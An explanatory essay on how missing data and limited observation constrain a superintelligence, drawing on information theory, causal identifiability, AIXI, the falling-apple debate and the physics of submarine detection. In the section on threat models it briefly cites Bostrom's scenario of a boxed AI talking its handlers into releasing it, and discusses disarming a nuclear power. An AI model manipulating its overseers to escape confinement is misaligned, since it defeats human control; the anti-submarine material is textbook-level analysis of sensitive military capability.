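# Limits that missing data and poor observation place on a superintelligence

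## What the claim says and what it depends on

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, and people who study the subject disagree about how much one could do. Some writers think enough intelligence could solve nearly any problem. Others reply that reasoning cannot supply facts that nobody has observed, such as the position of a hidden submarine or the result of an experiment that has not been run. The disagreement matters for assessing the risk of catastrophe from AI, because some accounts of that risk depend on an AI system finding out things that people do not know or are trying to hide.

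*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes the definition concrete by describing a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses "superintelligence" for something stronger, a reasoner with as much computing power and memory as one likes, subject only to the laws of physics. Any limit on that ideal reasoner also limits every weaker one.

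### Two views of what intelligence can do

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) states the optimistic claim that a superintelligence could solve, or at least help people with, almost any problem one can name. His list of likely inventions includes weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" and the means to eliminate ageing and disease. The claim has two qualifications. Helping with a problem is less than solving it, and the superintelligence that Bostrom describes as ending disease and poverty already has advanced nanotechnology, so it has powerful instruments in addition to great intelligence.

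Heninger and Johnson, who dispute the claim that intelligence reaches so far, collect two reasons for believing it. It would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were near the maximum possible intelligence, and AI systems already outperform people at some tasks. An older picture of a predictable world lies behind both reasons. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could use this knowledge to calculate the whole future and the whole past. His thought experiment assumes a complete set of observations and does not explain how the intellect got them. Heninger and Johnson object to the picture on different grounds, using the mathematics of chaos, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially.

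A bolder version of the optimistic claim holds that a superintelligence would need very little data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that argues the point, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that observations must suit the purpose. For example, a photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information, even at 400 megapixels. Titotal concedes that a real AI system would have far more data than a few frames of video.

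Economists have a more exact form of the sceptical view. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, start from what their field calls an identification problem, a gap in knowledge that does not shrink as the sample grows. Surveys are the standard example. Suppose that 67 percent of households answer a questionnaire, about the response rate of the main US household survey in July 2025, and that 60 percent of those who answer are in debt (a figure invented for illustration). If none of the households that did not answer is in debt, the share among all households is 40 percent. If all of them are, the share is 73 percent. The data are consistent with any share in between, a range 33 percentage points wide because 33 percent of households did not answer. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires would not narrow the range if the response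 rate stayed the same.

The range of possible answers can be narrowed with a different kind of data, such as administrative records of the households that did not respond. It can also be narrowed with an assumption, for instance that those households resemble the ones that did, but Dominitz and Manski warn that a stronger assumption gives a more precise but less credible answer. They see no sign that AI systems built on present machine-learning methods will be better than people at finding credible assumptions, though they do not rule out that some future approach will.

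The 33-point range deserves more confidence than their forecast about AI. The range is arithmetic and holds for any reasoner. The forecast rests largely on their reading of published machine-learning research, where researchers usually fill in missing values by assuming they resemble the recorded ones. That reading is much weaker evidence about a system that considers why people refuse to answer, or that obtains the missing records.

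### Observation, noise and Bayesian updating

An observation, in this debate, is any measurement or record that reaches the reasoner, such as an instrument reading, a photograph, a document or someone's answer to a question. It is useful only to the extent that it depends on what the reasoner wants to know. Noise is variation in a measurement that comes from anything else. In titotal's example, two apples half a metre apart attract each other by gravity with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. A webcam pointed at the apples records the effect of the breeze, which masks the pull between them.

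Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how far an observation should change a belief. The reasoner begins with odds for and against a hypothesis and multiplies them by a ratio, which compares how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if true) ÷ P(observation if false)

A playing card lies face down, and the odds that it is red are 1 to 1. A friend who glimpses it in poor light, and who names the right colour four times out of five in such light, says "red". The friend is four times as likely to say this if the card is red (0.8) as if it is black (0.2), so the odds are multiplied by 4 and become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable friend glimpses the card independently and also says "red", the odds rise to 16 to 1, about 94 percent. If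 the second friend only repeats what the first one said, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If nobody has glimpsed the card, there is no evidence to change the odds, and they remain 1 to 1 whether a child or a superintelligence is estimating them.

Neither side needs to dispute this rule. Yudkowsky himself infers from it that one more bit of data, equivalent to one answer to a yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. A reasoner may need six such answers to be sure of naming one card out of 52, because five can distinguish only 32 cards. The two sides disagree about how close people already are to such limits, and how often a real problem resembles the card that nobody has glimpsed.

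### The limits listed in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously as a near prospect, but they state flatly in the Google DeepMind report that such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They describe six kinds of fundamental limit, which are paraphrased in the table below.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed at which information travels, the energy needed to erase a bit, the maximum speed of computation, and the amount of information that fits into a finite space with finite energy |
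| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace with enough precision, for example on weather, living organisms, economies or societies, which run at the world's own pace |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but physically out of reach; building the others takes time, energy and materials |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision, which limit both prediction and control |
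| Complexity theory | Problems whose exact solution takes too many computing steps, although approximate solutions often do well at far lower cost |
| Logic | Questions that no proof or program can settle, as in Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop) |

The very short entry on ignorance is the one most relevant to missing data and poor observation. Observability is how fully someone can work out a system's state from the available measurements, and controllability is how far the available actions can steer the system. The entry covers data that nobody collected, signals too weak for the sensor, and systems in which small errors grow, though these cases may behave quite differently in practice. Slow experiments come under "real time" instead. Deliberate concealment has no entry, although it also produces ignorance.

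Genewein and colleagues attach a warning to the list. The limits, they write, do not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the climate of pre-industrial times. They explain the difficulty with chess. Provably perfect play requires a search through a tree of possible games so large that even very advanced computers could not finish it, so a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess. That hardly matters to anyone sitting across the board from it, because good rules of thumb and partial search produce extremely strong play at a tiny fraction of the cost. A limit with practical force would have to show that a problem is hard and also that no good approximation to its solution exists, and theorists know much less about that. The report also allows that the fundamental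 limits may leave "quite some slack" compared with what practical systems reach. (Its ideal learner, AIXI, which marks the theoretical ceiling on learning from data, is impossible to compute.)

The chess example is about computation and applies only partly to observation. No rule of thumb gives better than a 1-in-52 chance of guessing a card drawn from a well-shuffled deck, so here the limit on information is also the practical limit. Most important facts are less isolated than the card. They leave traces in other things that someone has measured or could measure, and how well they can be guessed depends on those traces. That has to be worked out case by case, so a general statement that superintelligence has limits settles little.

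### Four questions to ask of any limit

The claim that missing observations would hold back a superintelligence runs together four separate questions:

1. Does a hard limit exist, that is, a bound that no amount of reasoning can pass with the same observations and the same means of action?
2. How much headroom remains below it, headroom being the gap between the best present performance and the hard limit?
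3. Can another route avoid the limit, by way of different observations, different actions or a different plan?
4. Does the limit bind on a step that a catastrophe needs?

The face-down card shows how little follows from the existence of a hard limit. The limit here is that nobody can name a card from a well-shuffled deck more often than one time in 52. The headroom depends on the deal. With a fresh deck it is zero, since a beginner guesses as well as anyone. If forty cards have already been dealt face up, a player who remembers them all has a one-in-twelve chance, while one who remembers none has a one-in-52 chance, so there is considerable headroom for a better mind. There are also other routes to the answer, such as turning the card over or bribing the dealer. And the card may not matter, because a player whose hand already beats every card it could be will win without knowing it.

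Disputes about superintelligence often move from the existence of a limit to a conclusion about headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small for two reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They argue that some important tasks are too hard in this way, while many others leave ample headroom. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that the essay should have kept the question of limits separate from the question of headroom. The commenter noted that an AI system able to do the work of ten trillion clever and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, would be far above us without being omniscient. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a supernova,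 whose power output is enormous but also bounded. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025) argues from the feats of exceptional people, which already surprise most readers. Such examples are a good reason to distrust low guesses about the ceiling, but estimating where it lies requires separate numbers for each kind of task.

Ways to succeed without prediction get less attention than they should. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy observed that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it, but also by building roofs and drainage that work whatever the weather. A capable planner would likewise prefer plans that don't depend on an unpredictable detail. This is a serious objection to any argument that concludes a superintelligence cannot succeed just because it cannot predict. The objection has less force when the plan depends on a single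 hidden fact.

Whether a plan depends on such a fact varies with the threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Two passages in Bostrom's paper illustrate this. One concerns disarming a nuclear power. Doing so safely requires finding every weapon that could be fired in return, including any the state has hidden, so a limit on observation could stop the plan outright. In the other, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text link to the outside, might talk its handlers into releasing it. It would need to learn something about the handlers, but every message they typed would give it new observations.

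## How much can be inferred from a fixed body of data

Information theory, a branch of mathematics, sets limits on what a reasoner can conclude from existing records if it can make no new measurements. These limits apply to every method of analysis, including those not yet invented. People can calculate the limit for simple questions, and have sometimes already reached it, but nobody knows where it lies for rich data such as video.

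### Mutual information

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. A question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of uncertainty. If a yes-or-no question has probability p of "yes", its uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = p × log₂(1 ÷ p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − p))

The mutual information between an observation and the truth is the average amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the truth. Suppose a friend glimpses a face-down card and names the right colour four times out of five. Before the report, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour. Afterwards, one colour has a probability of 80 percent, which leaves H(0.8) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the report provides 0.28 bits of information. A second, equally reliable friend who glimpses the card independently adds only 0.18 bits, because the two reports partly overlap.

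Analysis cannot increase the mutual information between a dataset and the world. This is the data processing inequality. If V is the truth, Y the data and C a conclusion that someone draws from the data alone, then

I(V; C) ≤ I(V; Y)

The truth can influence the conclusion only through the data. If two different number plates would leave exactly the same smudge on a photograph, no software can tell from the smudge which plate the car had.

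Software that has processed millions of other photographs may sharpen a blurred plate correctly, because it has learned what letters look like and how lenses blur them. The phrase "from the data alone" covers those photographs too, so they belong in Y. For a superintelligence, Y is everything it has ever read or recorded, so the inequality allows it to infer much more from one photograph than a person who knows less.

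### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest tool for proving such impossibility results and arguably still the most versatile. In words, someone who must pick one answer out of many, with information that covers only part of the uncertainty, will be wrong at least a certain share of the time. For M equally likely answers,

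P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂ M

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the right answer and the data. Suppose that a lost object lies in one of a million equally likely places, which is about 20 bits of uncertainty, and that all existing records together carry 8 bits about its location. Anyone who names a single place will then be wrong at least 55 percent of the time.

A looser goal lowers this minimum. If naming the right block of 1,000 places is enough, the same 8 bits permit an error rate as low as about 10 percent. Whether a shortage of information stops a plan depends on how exact an answer the plan needs.

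How much can be inferred also depends on which measurements are made. Finding one number out of a million takes about 20 yes-or-no questions if each question splits the remaining numbers in half, because each answer then gives close to one bit. If each question names a single number, nearly every answer gives very little information, and the search takes half a million questions on average. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the bound for a reasoner that chooses each measurement in light of earlier results. A reasoner with a fixed body of data cannot do this, because someone else has already chosen the measurements.

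### Telling two coins apart

One coin is fair and another lands heads 51 percent of the time. A reasoner receives one of them and must decide which it is, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.51 ÷ 0.50 = 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best possible test multiplies these ratios together and compares the result with a threshold. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) builds on their result. For the two coins, the test is to count heads and answer "biased" if they make up more than 50.5 percent of the flips.

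The number of flips depends on how far luck can shift the share of heads. After n flips the standard deviation of that share is about 0.5 ÷ √n. A normal curve has 5 percent of its area beyond 1.645 standard deviations on one side. The threshold lies half a percentage point from each coin's true share, so that half-point must equal 1.645 standard deviations:

1.645 × 0.5 ÷ √n = 0.005, so √n = 164.5 and n ≈ 27,000

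In 27,000 flips, a fair coin gives 13,500 heads on average and a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time gives 13,770. A superintelligence would need as many flips to tell them apart as a student with a tally sheet. The number needed rises steeply as the bias shrinks, and a coin that lands heads 50.1 percent of the time requires 2.7 million flips. Greater certainty adds far fewer. With the 51 percent coin, about 54,000 flips are enough to reduce the chance of mistaking either coin for the other to 1 percent.

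Fano's inequality gives a lower figure for the original problem. In its form for two candidates, an error rate of 5 percent requires at least 1 − H(0.05) = 0.71 bits. One flip carries about 0.000072 bits, so any test needs at least about 9,900 flips. The true figure is higher because the flips give overlapping information, as the two friends' reports did. The inequality is useful in problems where nobody knows the best test, even if the minimum it gives is too low by a factor of three.

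Other evidence, such as the coin's weight or its maker's records, can replace the flips. Pensia and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a reasoner needs no flips because its initial uncertainty is already smaller than the average error it can accept.

### Identifiability

With enough flips, we can estimate a coin's bias as precisely as we like. Other questions are unidentifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind can't settle them. One example is the share of households in debt when a third of them never answer the survey. Another arises when doctors record only whether a gene is active in each patient and whether the patient has a disease. Suppose half the patients have the active gene, half have the disease, and 80 percent have both or neither. The gene's activity could cause the disease, or the disease could switch on the gene, and either would fit these figures equally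 well.

| | Gene drives disease | Disease drives gene |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with both | 40% | 40% |
| Patients with the active gene only | 10% | 10% |
| Patients with the disease only | 10% | 10% |
| Patients with neither | 40% | 40% |
| Share with the disease if doctors switch the gene on in everyone | 80% | 50% |

The first four rows are identical, so each new patient record multiplies the odds by 1, and even a billion records would leave them unchanged. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that almost any pattern of frequencies for two quantities fits both causal directions. An intervention distinguishes the two directions. If doctors switched the gene on in about thirty randomly chosen patients, they could tell 80 percent from 50 percent with the same 5 percent error as in the coin example.

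A superintelligence without a laboratory has some substitutes for experiments. A mutation that happens to switch the gene on in some families takes the place of doctors switching it on, and dated records might show which change came first. These are new kinds of data, though they may already be in an archive where nobody has looked for them.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the theoretical ideal of learning from data. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations as a hypothesis. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and Bayesian updating then adjusts the weights as observations come in. AIXI, the ideal agent in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, uses the weighted mixture of programs to choose the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It experiments when the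 knowledge gained is likely to increase that reward.

A short argument shows why such a learner needs so little data. Suppose that the world is deterministic, that each observation is a yes or a no, and that the learner always predicts the answer backed by programs with more total weight. Each wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is its length in bits, and keeps it. More than K mistakes would leave less total weight than the true program has alone, which is impossible. If a 1,000-bit program describes the world, the learner therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the record grows.

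The proved results are about averages. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no predictor has a lower total error than Solomonoff induction on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight, and no agent expects more reward than AIXI on the same average. AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every world, and a specialised method may beat it on a narrow set of tasks. The average also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a constant, which hardly matters with unlimited data but may matter a lot when data is scarce.

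The ideal agent, AIXI, differs from any real machine in two further ways. It is not computable, so real algorithms can only approximate it from below, and brute-force versions of them need rapidly growing amounts of computation for small gains in intelligence. AIXI also considers only computable worlds, so it cannot reason about itself as part of its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addressed this second problem.

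The limits above also apply to the ideal learner. If two programs produce the same observations forever, the learner never changes their relative weights. It favours the shorter program, but that preference comes from its starting assumptions, not from the data. AIXI would also have to intervene to settle the question of the gene and the disease.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved that a broad class of general agents must learn how their surroundings work. Some AI researchers had hoped to build general agents that simply react well without learning this. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of those probabilities. The agent sees the state of the world completely and is given goals of up to n steps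 in sequence. Its chance of achieving any such goal is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

The theorem states that anyone who can watch this agent choose can work out a world model from its choices alone. For a transition whose true probability is P, the error is no larger than

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so a series of such choices narrows the range in which a transition's probability can lie. If an agent achieves goals of 51 steps at 90 percent of the best possible success rate, its choices reveal the probability of a 50 percent transition to within 11 percentage points. At 501 steps, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Richens and colleagues also tried the method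 on trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

One inferred limit on advanced AI is that no agent can be guaranteed to succeed across a range of long tasks where nobody can feasibly learn how the world behaves. The agent would have to learn as it went along, only as fast as the world responds.

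The conclusion follows for that kind of guarantee, but it has limits. The guarantee compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same world, so pure chance doesn't count against it. An agent that knows a die is fair has a perfect model of the die. The theorem concerns competence at a whole set of goals, so an agent without an accurate world model could still carry out one particular plan that works under many different dynamics. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model. An agent can also meet the guarantee with a poor model of rare events. For the 51-step agent, the permitted error on a one-in-a-thousand transition is nearly seven times the transition's probability.

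The proof also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which is not true when observation is poor. Richens and colleagues think the constraints are probably stronger when part of the world is hidden, but they have not proved it.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that people infer far less from their data than they could. In the story, flickering stars encode a picture of about four million bits. A humanity with an average IQ of 140 studies it for ten years and arrives at two rival theories, one of which treats the picture as a projection from a five-dimensional space. A second picture supports that theory, and a third forces a major revision of its laws of motion. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of what he observed. He grants that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The story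 only illustrates his argument, since he decided what the stars would reveal.

The claim about the webcam and the apple includes the qualification that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". The claim has some merit because the laws of physics are short. Even if it took several thousand bits to write general relativity as a program, a single frame from a basic webcam holds about seven million. That is enough bits, so the claim depends on whether they carry any information about gravity.

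In reply, titotal separates inventing a theory from deducing it. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing anything. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean deduction, that is, that the superintelligence would rate Newton's law as highly probable after three frames and take general relativity seriously after even less. Titotal grants that a few frames would reveal a good deal. Two frames in which the apple turns slightly suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and a few more suggest constant acceleration. Further frames soon add very little, because frame 21 looks just as anyone would expect from the first 20.

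Constant acceleration is not enough to infer a law of gravity. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other, which counts against the idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the reasoner has to suppose that an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view lies far outside the picture. The frames also contain no usable sign that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Over a drop of one metre, the difference between such a force and a constant one moves the apple by about 50 billionths of a metre, while one pixel covers about a millimetre, nearly 20,000 times as much. Near the Earth, the difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is smaller still. Each frame therefore barely changes the odds between these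 theories.

Titotal's own pictures of an apple and of grass came from computer graphics software that contained neither law of gravity, so no amount of study could have extracted either law from the pictures.

Yudkowsky's sentence may well be true as a claim about raising a hypothesis. Mathematicians had worked out curved geometry before Einstein needed it, and a reasoner that went through short theories would eventually reach general relativity. How high the theory ranked would depend on how simplicity was measured, since Einstein's equation is compact if the concepts of curved geometry are already available. But the reasoner would then have reached the theory by computation, and observing the apple would have contributed almost nothing.

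Titotal is right, however, that confirming the theory takes further observations. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. To test Einstein against Newton, astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse and looked for a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. A mind that had already thought of both theories would still have needed those observations, but it would have known at once which ones to make, which could save a great deal of time. Titotal agrees that an AI system could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did, given the same experiments.

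### Questions that existing knowledge already answers

Mathematics is the opposite case, because the answer to a mathematical question can follow from what people already know. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, stayed open for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein confirmed with separate checks that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof required no new observations of the physical world. Neither did the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic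 and OpenAI released three days later, which settled a question from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require.

Getting from the axioms to the answer still took a great deal of work, all of it inference. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and describes months of repeated attempts under expert guidance.

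By the standard measures of information theory, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add no information, because a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have had no uncertainty about the hypothesis to begin with. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that these measures fail here because they assume such a reasoner, while real ones gain usable knowledge by computing. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned megabytes of strategy by playing against itself, but by the data processing inequality, none of that strategy would count as new information.

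One of their experiments shows how data can look random to a model that fails to infer the rule behind it. They used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule computes each new row from the one before. They trained language models on 100 million tokens of examples to predict the row that results after 48 steps. The models learned one rule quickly and made slow, steady progress on another, but they made no progress on the rule known as rule 30, even as they saw more examples. Yet the starting row completely determines the result, and only 256 such rules exist, so a program that tried them all would find the right one from a few examples.

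Some inferences will stay out of reach even for a superintelligence. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. With unlimited computation, one could usually recover the key from the string, but cryptographers believe that no feasible computation can distinguish the string from random digits. Weak generators lack this protection, and in October 2026 the seeds of a US elliptic-curve standard turned out to have come from one.

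Nobody has measured how much of what looks like missing data is really missing inference, and the share surely varies from field to field. The case of general relativity involved both. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, but more than half a century passed before anyone made sense of it. Detecting the bending of starlight, however, required a new observation. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that people can leave enormous amounts of inference undone, at least where the premises are complete and free of noise. They are also a reason to treat experts' failure to find an answer in a body of data as only weak evidence that the answer is absent. A calculation like the one for the coins is much stronger evidence, as is a demonstration that the rival explanations predict the same observations.

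## Detecting submarines and what better analysis can add to a sensor

The arithmetic of the two coins also applies to submarine detection. Physicists know how sound fades in water and how noise masks a faint signal, so they can say which parts of the task depend on analysis and which on the sensor. This matters because submarines carry the nuclear weapons that are hardest to destroy in a surprise attack.

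### Missile submarines and second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Nobody can safely attack a state that has it. Missile silos cannot move and satellites can photograph them, so several nuclear powers keep part of their arsenal on nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay submerged for months. Britain relies on them entirely. The US has fourteen, according to the Hoover Institution, and only some are at sea at any time.

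Nuclear submarines are very hard to hear. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that they occasionally collide because neither crew detects the other, as a British and a French submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Missile submarines were not always so safe. During the Cold War the US Navy often followed Soviet ones on patrol, and Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the navy could "know exactly where they were". Soviet boats were noisy, and many had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* recounts that the US advantage began to erode in the mid-1970s. A spy ring had told the Soviet Union how easily the US could hear its submarines, and Soviet engineers began making them quieter.

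### The passive sonar equation

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, but low-frequency sound carries a long way through it. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to listen for a submarine without giving off any sound. Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB multiplies the power by ten. Multiplying powers then becomes adding decibels, and the whole problem fits into one sum. Textbooks such as Robert Urick's *Principles of Underwater Sound* (1983) explain that a listener can detect a submarine if

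SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

- **SL**, the source level, is the strength of the sound that the submarine gives off, as it would be one metre away.
- **TL**, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the hydrophones.
- **NL**, the noise level, is the background at the hydrophones from waves, shipping, animals and the listener's own machinery.
- **AG**, the array gain, is the improvement from combining many hydrophones. The submarine's sound reaches them in a regular pattern and adds up, while most of the noise does not. If the noise at each hydrophone is independent, 100 of them give a gain of 100 times, or 20 dB.
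- **DT**, the detection threshold, is the signal-to-noise ratio at which the listener can report a submarine with acceptable chances of error.

The left-hand side is the signal-to-noise ratio that the array delivers, meaning the strength of the submarine's sound relative to the background.

In the simplest case sound spreads out evenly in all directions, over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the distance. With the distance r in metres, the loss is then

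TL = 20 × log₁₀(r)

Suppose that a vessel has a source level of 130 dB, the noise level is 70 dB, the array gain is 20 dB and the threshold is 10 dB (these are invented round numbers). The listener can detect the vessel if the sound loses no more than 130 − 70 + 20 − 10 = 70 dB on the way, which corresponds to a range of about 3.2 kilometres. A 10 dB improvement raises the permitted loss to 80 dB and the range to 10 kilometres. In general, each 10 dB improvement multiplies the range by about 3.2 and the area within range by 10.

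The 10 dB can come from any term. Ten times as many hydrophones would provide it, or processing that works at a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio. A submarine that is 10 dB quieter or a sea that is 10 dB noisier would cancel the gain. Stefanick reports that shipping has recently raised the background noise in one Arctic sea by about 10 dB in ten years.

Sound in real water does not follow the simple formula exactly. In shallow seas, the surface and the seabed confine the sound, which can slow its spreading, but the seabed also absorbs some of it. On one continental slope, the measured transmission loss changed by 20 to 30 dB with small changes in direction. Under the simple formula, a difference that large corresponds to a factor of 10 to 30 in range, so a listener who can predict how sound travels in a particular place has a real advantage.

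### What longer listening can do

An energy detector adds up sound power over a period and checks whether the total is more than noise alone would produce. The random variation in the average power shrinks with the square root of the listening time, so detecting a signal ten times weaker (a gain of 10 dB) takes 100 times as long. The same rule applied to the coins, where detecting a tenth of the bias took a hundred times as many flips.

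If one minute was enough before, the listener now needs an hour and forty minutes. A submarine moving at 5 kilometres an hour travels more than 8 kilometres in that time.

When a listener knows the noise level, but knows only that the submarine's sound resembles random noise, no test on the same recording beats the energy detector. A superintelligence could do better only by knowing more. If it knew that a machine on board hums at a fixed pitch, it could filter out everything else, and listening ten times as long would give the full 10 dB as long as the hum stayed perfectly steady. The ocean limits this gain too, because sound loses its regularity as it travels, both over time and from one hydrophone to the next, as Stefanick points out.

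Longer listening does not help when the background noise level is uncertain. Suppose the background may be up to 10 percent louder than the listener assumes, and a submarine adds 5 percent to the power received. Either a submarine or a louder background could then explain the total, however long the recording. The listener needs a different kind of data, such as a comparison between directions, because a submarine adds sound from only one direction.

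### False alarms and tracking

Searching the ocean involves many separate decisions about whether a submarine is present. If a patrol area is divided into a million cells and the detector wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000 empty cells, each look at the whole area produces about 100 false contacts. If ten submarines are present and the detector finds each one 90 percent of the time, about 9 of the 109 contacts are real.

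The searcher can manage purely random noise by raising the threshold and listening longer. Raising the threshold until only one empty cell in a million gives a false alarm leaves one false contact per look. If the noise follows a bell curve, this lowers the chance of detecting each submarine from 90 to 60 percent, but listening about one and a half times as long restores it to 90 percent.

Whales, wrecks and surface ships are harder to deal with because they are real objects, so listening longer makes them clearer. Telling them apart from submarines is a pattern recognition task, and AI has become much better at such tasks. Much of what better analysis can still add may come from this. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert quoted in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), argues that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but struggle to sort the data, which is more plentiful and messier than people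 can manage.

A single contact soon goes out of date, so the searcher must link successive contacts into a track. False contacts can also line up into plausible tracks, and the number of these grows quickly. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms exceed a density that depends on the system, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing. This is a hard limit, but only for a given set of sensors and a given target. More frequent looks or sensors that make fewer errors would move it.

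Communication under water is slow, so many sensor systems send only a brief report of each contact and discard the rest of the recording before tracking begins. Software that receives the raw data can add up faint traces from several sensors before it determines whether a submarine is there. It finds weaker targets and produces fewer false tracks, but sending the raw data requires a much better communication network.

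### Radar, lasers and magnetic sensors

Other methods avoid the noise of the ocean but have different physical limits. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so radar satellites can detect a submerged submarine only by the marks it leaves on the surface. A moving submarine creates a turbulent wake and waves within the water, which may reach the surface some way behind it. The marks are fainter when the submarine is deeper or slower, and wind hides them among ordinary waves. Some commercial radar satellites can show details 25 centimetres across, but a sharper image does not help much if the mark is fainter than the waves around it. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably track slow, deep submarines in the open ocean.

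A laser can detect the hull itself by timing the light that bounces back. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a depth of 200 metres for this method, and Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, mentions a Chinese effort to reach 500. The additional 300 metres are much harder than the first 200 because each metre of water removes a fixed share of the remaining light. If clear water halves a beam every 25 metres, the light is halved 16 times on its way to 200 metres and back, and 40 times on its way to 500 metres and back. The deeper target then returns about 17 million times less light, and better analysis of the signal cannot make up that difference.

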